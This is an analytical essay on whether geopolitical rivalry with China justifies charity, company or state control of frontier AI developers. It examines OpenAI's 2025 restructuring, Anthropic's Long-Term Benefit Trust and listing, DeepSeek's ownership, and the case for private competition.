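# Geopolitical rivalry as an argument about who should build frontier AI: nonprofits, companies or governments

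## The rivalry argument and the institutions it is used to defend

The rivalry argument is the claim that competition with another state justifies a particular owner, controller or legal form for the organisations that build the most capable AI systems. When Americans make the argument, the rival is nearly always China. These organisations, called frontier AI developers or labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Several say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Definitions vary by author, especially for AGI.

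Fear of a rival does not settle who should build frontier AI, because people have used it to defend incompatible institutions. In March 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, wrote to the White House that the American lead over China was "not wide and is narrowing", and asked for fewer rules on private companies, according to Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used the same contest to argue for a national project, a single frontier programme under one government, which people often compare to the Manhattan Project. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes governments in India, Europe and the Gulf putting public money into AI because no serious state wants its economy and defence to rest entirely on private or foreign systems. Barnett and Scher (2025), in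 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, take rivalry between states as given and want governments to prepare a worldwide halt.

### Four premises

The argument needs all of the following:

1. Advanced AI gives its holder a large strategic advantage.
2. A rival state could build it, steal it or buy it.
3. The rival's having it would be worse than one's own side having it.
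4. Institution X gains or keeps the lead better than the alternatives do.

The lead is the time, usually in months, by which one country's best developers are ahead of another's. The rivalry argument can be used to defend a charity, a company, a ministry or a treaty organisation.

People in every camp believe that AI could bring a large strategic advantage. Donald Trump, in his foreword to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Time reported that officials expect AGI to speed up surveillance, military research and cyber-offence, and that the first nation to develop it might find a way to take an adversary's nuclear arsenal offline. Barnett and Scher, who think the present course will probably end in catastrophe, also expect AI to upset the balance of power between nations. Ackerman (2026), in *We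 Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of private hands.

There is nearly as much agreement that a rival could get hold of the technology. On the day of Trump's second inauguration, in January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that performed comparably to some of OpenAI's best and, by DeepSeek's own figures, cost far less. Until then, Washington had assumed it had a comfortable lead. Lehane cited the model as a reason to deregulate. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points instead to Chinese strength in open-weight models and calls for American labs to release more of their own. (A model's weights are the numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies them can run the model, and anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.) Barnett and Scher consider keeping ahead of other countries one of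 the hard problems a US national project would face.

The rivalry argument holds that it would be worse for the rival to have frontier AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said no American should accept China pulling ahead in AI and growing richer and militarily stronger from it. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, also wants the United States to win, but he told Time that winning requires safety because the point is to have AI that works for people. Barnett and Scher count a stable, global authoritarian regime among the catastrophes to avoid.

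A little notation shows why all this agreement leaves the choice of institution open. Let D be how much worse it would be for the rival to hold advanced AI than for one's own side to hold it. Let p(X) be the chance that one's own side is ahead when it counts, given that institution X does the building. As far as rivalry goes, X is better than Y by

(p(X) − p(Y)) × D.

The claims about strategic advantage and the rival's character make D large, and the claim that the rival could build, steal or buy the technology keeps p(X) below 1. None of these claims helps establish whether p is higher for a company or for a ministry, and the sign of the whole expression depends on that alone. But a large D makes small differences in p matter a great deal, perhaps enough to outweigh accidents or abuses of power at home. An advocate who has persuaded an audience that D is enormous therefore needs only a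 weak argument that their favoured institution is slightly faster.

The dispute is therefore about what makes a developer fast and what keeps its work out of a rival's hands. Sacks argues that regulation slows American companies and that China will benefit from the delay. Vice President J.D. Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes demands for central management or public ownership as a reflex that accompanies every major technological revolution. Barnett and Scher compare the options more systematically. They argue that a US national project could impose safeguards centrally and would limit the spread of dangerous models, but would start an arms race. They think light-touch private development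 brings economic benefits fastest but lets companies race each other and lets capabilities spread. They rate the danger of losing control of the AI as high in both cases, misuse as low under the project and high under private development, and war as high under the project and medium under private development. These ratings are their judgements, not measurements, but they show how someone could accept the whole rivalry argument and still choose either institution, depending on which danger worried them more.

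There is also less agreement on the earlier premises than there appears to be. Dean Ball, who worked on the Action Plan in the White House, told Time that most people in the administration think talk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, is overblown. Someone with that view can still want American companies to win a valuable market with military uses. That might justify lighter regulation, but hardly a government takeover of the industry.

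"One's own side" is ambiguous too. Ackerman's complaint is about the oligarchs who own American AI, and a reader who shares it would take little comfort in an American win. D depends partly on who at home would hold the technology, so the choice of institution enters the argument earlier than the list suggests. The feared holder also need not be a state. OpenAI (2015) justified its founding as a charity by saying that, once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). In both cases the builders worried about who would otherwise lead and offered a new institution as the answer.

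Some people reject the argument entirely. The Common Dreams opinion piece *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* treats the "China threat" as a performance by technology executives and officials who need to sell an unpopular programme, and cites polls such as Gallup's finding that 71% of Americans oppose data centres in their area. That opposition gives the industry a motive to talk up a foreign threat, but it doesn't show that the threat is false, which would take evidence about China's aims and abilities.

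### Two meanings of foreign acquisition

"Foreign acquisition" can mean that a rival state obtains the technology, or that a foreign buyer gains ownership of a developer or influence over it.

A rival can obtain the technology without buying shares through distillation, which means training a smaller model to copy the behaviour of a stronger one. According to the Manhattan Institute, American labs are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a promise that competition law will not punish them for cooperating against Chinese theft and distillation.

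Suppose a foreign fund bid for control of OpenAI's operating company. Under a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit that controls the company would have to approve the sale and give the Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before consenting. The federal government could separately review the bid through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases and some minority investments for national-security risk.

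Foreign acquisition can mean stealing a model's weights or buying shares and gaining a seat on the developer's board. These call for different defences, since a veto over share sales wouldn't prevent the theft and guards at a data centre wouldn't limit the investor's influence. Anyone who cites foreign acquisition as a reason to favour an institution has to explain which of these it would prevent.

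### Who decides, who profits and who can stop a project

Under nonprofit control, a charity's board has the final say over a developer and is bound to a charitable purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Soft nationalization means that a government gains increasing control over private developers through contracts, rules and pressure, without owning them. Kalash uses a broader definition that includes equity stakes and public wealth funds, and by it he thinks nationalization has already begun.

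The table gives each form in its pure state.

| Form | Who decides | Who profits | Who can stop a project | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | A board bound to the charitable purpose | No owner; any surplus serves the purpose | The board; courts, if an attorney general sues to enforce the purpose | OpenAI, 2015 to 2019 |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors, who must weigh a public purpose against returns | Shareholders | The board, and whoever has the power to replace it | Anthropic; OpenAI Group |
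| Ordinary company | Directors whom shareholders elect | Shareholders | The board and chief executive; regulators where a law gives them the power | Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind |
| Directed private company | Private managers, within limits that the government sets | Shareholders | Managers; the government, through contracts, export controls or orders | Defence contractors come close |
| State-owned company | Managers whom the state appoints | The treasury or a public fund | The state, as owner | China Mobile, outside frontier AI |
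| National project | A government agency or appointed director | The state; contractors earn fees | The head of government; the legislature, through the budget | The Manhattan Project |
| Multinational project | A council of member states | Members, on terms they negotiate | The council, under its voting rules; a member can withdraw its own support | CERN, in physics |

Profit and control can come apart, and at the leading American labs they have.

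### The developers' present legal forms

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by a charity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, since the restructuring in October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, as the original nonprofit is now called, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that investors' profits are no longer capped, so all shareholders now gain in proportion to their shares. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it.

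Anthropic is a public benefit corporation controlled by a trust and its seven founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects and removes a majority of the directors and whose trustees are intended to have no financial interest in the company. A separate company belonging to the founders casts 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' special share carries a claim on profits. Public investors' shares do, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out that these investors will never have a majority of votes, however many shares they buy. Anthropic acknowledged that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. This would apply equally to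 foreign and domestic bidders.

The trust's power to stop a project is less clear. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and must work through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Meta builds its models in-house. Alphabet and Meta are both ordinary listed companies. xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026.

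In China, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is also a listed company, while DeepSeek is private. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns 67.4% of the firm, down from 81.65% in June, and it may list in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly told investors he remained committed to AGI.

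The Chinese state has an indirect stake in DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) found 31 new backers in the company register, including the internet firm Tencent and the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom. They invested through a partnership that Liang controls. Media reports say the round raised about 105.5 billion yuan at a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion, with up to 27% of the money coming from state capital. DeepSeek has not confirmed these figures. If they are right, investors bought about 17% of the company, and state investors bought just under 5% at most, not counting anything they acquired in the earlier round. For comparison, Kalash mentions that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake.

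The developer that most alarmed Washington is formally a private company controlled by its founder. But its ownership is a poor guide to how far Beijing could direct it, because Chinese law and content rules bind private firms regardless of who owns them.

### Timeline

- December 2015: OpenAI begins as a nonprofit, with the aim of building value "for everyone rather than shareholders".
- 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control.
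- 2021: Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic.
- January 2025: DeepSeek's new model shakes Washington's confidence in the American lead.
- July 2025: Trump publishes the AI Action Plan, which favours lighter regulation and more data centres.
- October 2025: OpenAI turns its for-profit arm into a PBC under the OpenAI Foundation.
- June 2026: Trump says that the government may take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as reported in Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).
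- November 2026: Anthropic (2026) prices its shares at $83 for a Nasdaq listing, and new investors, some of them state-owned, appear in DeepSeek's company register.

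## Nonprofit control against for-profit capital

OpenAI's founders chose a public charity in 2015 because they thought it was the best way to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and they expected donations to cover the cost. The company's lawyers gave these reasons in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. A charity has no shareholders, so no owner is entitled to complain about lost profit if its board turns down an investor, gives research away or leaves a lucrative model unreleased.

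Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This complicates the rivalry argument, because a resident of Shanghai is as much a beneficiary as a resident of San Francisco. The directors can favour an American win only if they believe it would leave people in general better off. Politicians don't always describe the charity's purpose so broadly. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), the senator was thrilled that "a non-profit focusing on Americans' best interests" would stay in control.

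### The promise to stop competing

The clearest statement of the nonprofit case is the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018, when it was still wholly a charity. In it, OpenAI promised to publish most of its research for the time being, but expected to publish less later because of safety and security concerns. It also worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

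OpenAI's Charter commitment to assist a "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project could apply to a rival state's project, because the wording does not restrict who runs the project or where. But the Charter does not define either term or name anyone to judge whether a project qualifies, which leaves the judgement to OpenAI's own board. The board would need to know how close a foreign programme was to AGI and how carefully its engineers worked, and a government would probably keep both secret. American export controls might well forbid the assistance. The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", which would be a reason to hesitate before helping any government, including the American one.

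There is a deeper difficulty. Let D again stand for the harm of the rival, and not one's own side, holding advanced AI. Suppose that racing raises one's own side's chance of being ahead by Δp, and that the haste adds a risk of disaster with an expected cost of R. Racing is then worthwhile only if

Δp × D > R.

If the other project shares OpenAI's values, D is close to zero and even a small R makes stopping the better choice. If the project is run by a state that the board considers dangerous, D is large and stopping may or may not be the better choice. OpenAI's promise covers only the first, easier case. Anyone who accepts the rivalry argument's third premise, that the rival's having AGI would be worse, has more or less decided that the rival isn't value-aligned. The clause could therefore bind OpenAI in the case of a Chinese state project only if its board first stopped accepting the rivalry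 argument. It is more likely to apply to other American developers.

The promise to stop competing also has little legal force. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware secured a commitment that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company "will publish" the Charter, which describes those principles. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and lawyers from two advocacy groups, calls this an important concession because OpenAI's original plan had not mentioned the Charter. But the signatories add that the promise would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. They asked OpenAI to disclose how it would carry out the promise.

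Six months later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed five principles for the company and omitted the promise. He expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This commitment is weaker because a company that collaborates for a while and then proceeds has not stopped competing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the newer list had not formally replaced it.

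### The case for investors' capital

The for-profit case can start from the same Charter, in which OpenAI said it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. If that is right, the charity needs enough money to stay there. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that its 2020 language model, GPT-3, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. They wrote that the board had seen by 2018 that rising costs threatened the mission, and that donations could never have covered those costs.

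OpenAI named larger sums each time it argued that it needed more capital. In 2019 it said it would need billions of dollars for computing, talented people and AI supercomputers, TechCrunch reported. In December 2024 it had just raised $6.6 billion, the largest venture capital round in history according to Fortune (2024), and wrote that it once again needed more than it had imagined. By May 2025 it was speaking of hundreds of billions. The purpose had widened too, to making its services available to everyone who wanted them, and OpenAI said it was having to ration use. A charity that only wanted to do safety research on the strongest models would need a great deal of money, but perhaps not hundreds of billions.

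The evidence shows, at most, that nonprofit control and capped returns made it harder for OpenAI to raise capital, and that investors had enough bargaining power to demand a change. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because the structure offered no traditional, easily understood equity, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. But OpenAI had an interest in making this case, because it was asking a regulator not to block the change, and its record funding round closed under the old structure.

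Even if the money improves OpenAI's chance of leading, a charity has to weigh that against what it gives up. Let p be OpenAI's chance of being first and B the benefit to the world of OpenAI being first instead of a competitor. A restructuring that moves them from p₁ and B₁ to p₂ and B₂ is worthwhile only if p₂B₂ is greater than p₁B₁. Doubling the chance of leading is a net loss if the restructuring more than halves the benefit of OpenAI's lead. The two sides disagree about B, which neither has a way to measure. The lawyers argued that p would rise and treated B as fixed because the mission would stay the same. The critics argue, in effect, that B would fall because investors wanted OpenAI to loosen the control that made it preferable to an ordinary company.

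### How OpenAI used rivalry as a charity

OpenAI's leaders appealed to competition between states well before they had investors to satisfy. The New Yorker published an 18-month investigation of the company on 6 April 2026, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). From 2017, according to Landymore's summary in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he said he had "heard things". One official who looked into the claim concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, according to Kanchwala's account of the same investigation in *Sam Altman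 Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026).

The failure to find evidence of a secret project doesn't prove that there was none, but Altman made the claim and offered nothing to support it. He was also asking for public money, and in 2017 he presented the Chinese threat as a reason for Washington to fund a nonprofit. By December 2024, the month OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit, he was backing Donald Trump to help America defeat China in the AI race, according to *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024).

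The New Yorker also described a "countries plan" from 2017. Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global arms race, including an international body for cooperation on safety. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed that OpenAI enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding".

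In a simple version of Clark's comparison, two states each decide whether to pay OpenAI an amount c. If only one pays, it gains an advantage worth a and the other loses as much. If both pay, neither has an advantage and each is poorer by c. As long as a is larger than c, each state does better by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay and end up worse off than if neither had. OpenAI collects 2c, and it can charge more if the states fear each other more.

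OpenAI called this characterisation "ridiculous" and said that nobody took such a plan seriously. At most, it said, "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker, which said it had reviewed documents from the time, maintained that the plan was real, that executives liked it, and that they dropped it only after employees discussed quitting. Hedley later campaigned against the restructuring and Clark works for Anthropic, so neither named witness is neutral, and the documents matter more than their recollections. As PC Gamer reports it, the denial addresses the countries plan but not Altman's statements about China.

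If The New Yorker is right, this episode weakens the case for nonprofit control. OpenAI had no shareholders in 2017, yet its leaders considered selling competing governments what Hedley called potentially the most destructive technology ever invented. Employees stopped the plan, and there is no sign in these accounts that the charity's board did.

### From capped returns to a public benefit corporation

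In 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI notified investors that the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the cap as a safety measure, since unlimited returns might tempt a company to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. But the hundredfold cap was loose, and would not affect an investor until OpenAI had become one of the most profitable investments ever made.

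In November 2023, the board used its control to remove Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him after virtually all of OpenAI's employees backed him. The civic groups who later petitioned Bonta attributed this support to the employees' financial stakes, and OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". Whatever the employees' motives, the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not sustain the dismissal. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* calls this general difficulty the "superstakeholder problem". AI startups depend so heavily on scarce talent and on large technology companies' resources that a structure designed to restrain ordinary shareholders may restrain the wrong people. It recommends considering everyone a company pays in equity.

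In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control (OpenAI, 2024). The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation*, was that "major companies" were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would remain in control.

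In their letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers wrote of "intense competition from for-profit companies who are focused on private gain". They named Elon Musk's xAI, which had raised more than $12 billion, Meta, which planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Google, which had committed $75 billion. They warned that without more capital, AGI might end up "in the hands of a few powerful individuals and entities" with no express concern for the public. They didn't mention China, although two months earlier Chris Lehane had told the White House that the gap between the United States and China was narrowing. OpenAI can face competition from Google and DeepSeek at the same time, and a regulator whose job is to protect a charitable purpose has little use for an argument about national power. Still, OpenAI's argument for its restructuring had the same form as the geopolitical one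 but cited American companies instead of China.

The lawyers wrote that without the 2019 change OpenAI would have fallen behind companies with "no commitment to developing safe and socially beneficial AI". The Charter's promise to stop competing applies only to value-aligned, safety-conscious projects, so OpenAI would never have to stop competing with such companies. A promise like this constrains a developer less when it thinks worse of its competitors.

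Much of the letter answers the petition. The petitioners argued that OpenAI had failed to protect charitable assets and was breaking the conditions of its tax exemption, and that Bonta should have its charitable assets valued and given to independent charities. The lawyers replied that the nonprofit had transferred assets to the company in 2019 at an independently assessed fair value, in return for equity it still held. They added that a charity may own a business, giving the example of the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary develops the Firefox browser. They also denied that OpenAI meant to end the nonprofit's control. The denial was correct on 15 May, but it was a less fair reply to a petition written in April, when the December plan was the only one OpenAI had announced.

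Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, was suing it at the time, and one question before the court was whether his early donations had created an enforceable charitable trust. In February 2025 he had also bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, an offer OpenAI's lawyers dismissed as a sham. In a brief supporting his suit, former OpenAI employees called the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard ensuring OpenAI would never stray" from its mission. OpenAI's lawyers quoted those words to Bonta as praise for the 2019 structure. The former employees were praising it, but they were also arguing against giving it up.

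The lawyers quoted those words back to Bonta as praise for the 2019 structure. The former employees had indeed praised it, but while arguing against giving it up.

Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, allowed the restructuring to proceed on 28 October 2025. Jennings had reviewed it for more than a year and hired a financial adviser. The following summary draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison and the two states' conditions.

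| Question | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business? | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The PBC's board |
| Who appoints the company's directors? | The nonprofit governs the company directly | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The Foundation alone |
| What if profit and mission conflict? | Mission first | Directors balance the two, at best | Mission only, on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
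| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The PBC | The PBC, subject to the Foundation's safety powers |
| What can investors earn? | Capped returns | No cap, as OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 | No cap |
| What does the nonprofit own? | About 2%, and all profits above the caps | A reported $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, or about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares |
| What can the attorneys general oversee? | The whole enterprise, through the charity | The separate charity only | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the agreed conditions |

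Several conditions are meant to keep the Foundation's oversight effective. The chair of its safety and security committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. However, under California's memorandum, the Foundation controls the company only as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N, and the Foundation's board may give those up. Neither state's published conditions restrict foreign shareholders, such as the Gulf funds, although the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors limits what a shareholder could do.

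### Objections to the settlement

Not For Private Gain judged the result much better than the December plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. Its main concern was that the two boards had nearly the same members. In October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and they owed different duties in each role. If they come to think mainly as company directors, the Foundation's right to replace the company's directors means little, because they would be replacing themselves. The attorneys general responded to this risk with annual training and a requirement that, within a year, a second Foundation director not sit on the company's board. That is an improvement, but the two would still be a small minority of the Foundation's directors.

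Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the October 2025 holdings, and if each share carries one vote, they would need about nine-tenths of the stock the Foundation doesn't own, so they could not succeed without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Such a removal seems unlikely for now, but it would become more likely if new share issues diluted the Foundation's 26% stake.

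The rule that directors must consider only the mission is limited to safety and security. The signatories regretted that it leaves out lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission can also conflict. OpenAI's appeals to Washington about China therefore fall outside the strictest duty that the attorneys general obtained.

OpenAI also gave up its commitment that the nonprofit would govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology previously excluded AGI, which left the nonprofit free not to sell it, but now they include it. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until AGI is verified or 2030, whichever is earlier, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI has contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If OpenAI had been serious about being able to decline to race, the AGI exclusion was probably the most valuable thing it had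 to lose.

OpenAI's main answer to its critics is that the change makes the nonprofit rich. The Foundation has announced it will commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work on "AI resilience". Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how much money AGI makes. Let V be everything the company ever pays out, and C the most that investors and employees could have taken under the old caps. Once payouts passed the caps, the nonprofit would have received everything above them, or V − C. It now receives 0.26V, if its stake isn't diluted. Leaving aside the old 2% and the new warrant, the old right was worth more whenever V exceeded about 1.35 times C. OpenAI has never disclosed C. The nonprofit gains from the exchange if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but loses heavily if AGI produces the kind of fortune the caps were meant for.

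The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain's signatories feared that this would lead the Foundation to favour speed where the public would gain from caution, and that it might influence the safety committee's decisions on releasing models. The concern seems reasonable, because the body that can halt a release now also stands to gain a great deal from the company's growth.

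Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement when OpenAI restructured. This complaint deserves less weight than it has received because, under California's memorandum, the company's mission is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the duty to put that mission first on safety questions applies whatever wording OpenAI uses elsewhere.

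### Anthropic's trust and its share offering

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of a charity like OpenAI's. The trust has no claim on profits, so its trustees have no incentive to favor growth like the one the Foundation gets from its shares and warrant. The trustees also have less outside supervision. Bonta and Jennings could demand conditions from OpenAI because it was a charity that wanted to restructure, and attorneys general are the main regulators of charities but not of PBCs. Anthropic had no charity to restructure. By default, its directors follow Delaware's ordinary rule for PBCs, which lets them weigh safety against returns.

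Anthropic's share offering of November 2026 raised more than $100 billion, as WKNO reported, and left formal control with the trust and the founders. It changed who has money at stake, because Anthropic now has public shareholders and its employees' shares have a market price. This matters more if Zvi Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In that case Anthropic's employees would have a formal route, whereas OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and prevailed by threatening to leave. *Developments in the Law*, written before the offering, expressed doubt that either company's structure was well suited to ensuring safety, partly because of the influence of people paid in equity.

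The offering also bears on the for-profit case. OpenAI's lawyers had said that OpenAI's unusual structure drove investors away, and Anthropic then raised a record sum from investors who can never outvote its founders. Investors will evidently buy shares that give them little control. But Anthropic never capped their returns, and investors already know founder control from Meta and Alphabet. A charity that could halt the product and keep the profits above a ceiling would be asking investors to accept considerably more.

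## Leaving the frontier to competing private companies

Some people who fear a Chinese lead conclude that the American government should not interfere with the companies that build frontier AI. They argue that private firms built the strongest models, so putting officials in charge would give up America's lead. The economist Tyler Cowen made this case in The Free Press in March 2026, and Adam Thierer made a similar one for the R Street Institute that June.

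TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises Cowen's argument that top-down control worked for the atomic bomb, but the best AI models exist because private companies made them. He thinks this holds even in China, where the state is far more involved in the economy. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software projects. He argues that a move to bureaucratic procurement would destroy the companies making the progress.

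China is a useful test of the claim because its government has no objection to state control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) criticises American talk about dominance but agrees with Cowen on this point. It describes Chinese labs that depend on elite engineers, open research networks and room to experiment, and policy documents that stress attracting talent and reforming pay. A nationalised lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computing power. Beijing has mostly chosen to steer these firms, although it could compel them to do a great deal.

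Still, the lack of a government-built frontier model is weak evidence that governments can't build one, since none appears to have tried with a budget like OpenAI's or Google's. High salaries are an obstacle only if the researchers become civil servants. A government could hire contractors, as the Manhattan Project did, and let them pay market rates. The point about organisational capacity is stronger, because officials would still have to choose the contractors, write the requirements and notice when an approach had failed.

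Thierer objects to outright government ownership and also to equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships", which he counts as soft nationalization. In either case, he argues, officials would end up deciding which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed. He describes markets as a discovery process, in which competition between firms shows which ideas and business models work.

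### How competition could produce a lead

Nobody knows in advance which training method or product will succeed, so several firms try different ones with their investors' money. A firm that backs the wrong method generally loses some of that money, and its researchers leave for a firm that backed a better one. New investment follows them, without any official having to know beforehand which method was better.

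Suppose that each of n firms has a chance q of finding the next important method in time, and that one firm's success has no bearing on another's. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If four firms each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. A single national project would need a better than 76% chance of success to improve on that. It would have more money and computing power than any one firm, but these would help less if it spent them all on one mistaken idea.

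The calculation depends heavily on the firms being different. If all four train similar models on similar chips, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the true figure will be closer to 30%. Researchers who change employers take methods with them, which spreads good ideas quickly but also makes the firms more alike. A government can also run several attempts in parallel. The Manhattan Project pursued both uranium and plutonium bombs because its leaders didn't know which would work.

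The same formula applies to theft. If a rival state has a 10% chance of stealing the crucial method from each of four firms, it has a 34% chance of stealing it from at least one. Having more firms therefore raises both the country's chance of making a discovery and the rival's chance of stealing it. Which effect matters more depends on how well the firms guard their work and how quickly a stolen method goes out of date, and the argument from discovery can't settle either question.

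Market discipline also depends on investors bearing the losses. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the supposed race with China has helped make these firms look too strategically important to fail. If investors expect a rescue, taxpayers carry part of the risk and the market becomes a weak test of the companies. A president who believed that OpenAI's collapse would hand the future to China would find it hard to allow it. The more seriously a government takes the rivalry argument, the less it can rely on the market discipline that Cowen and Thierer defend.

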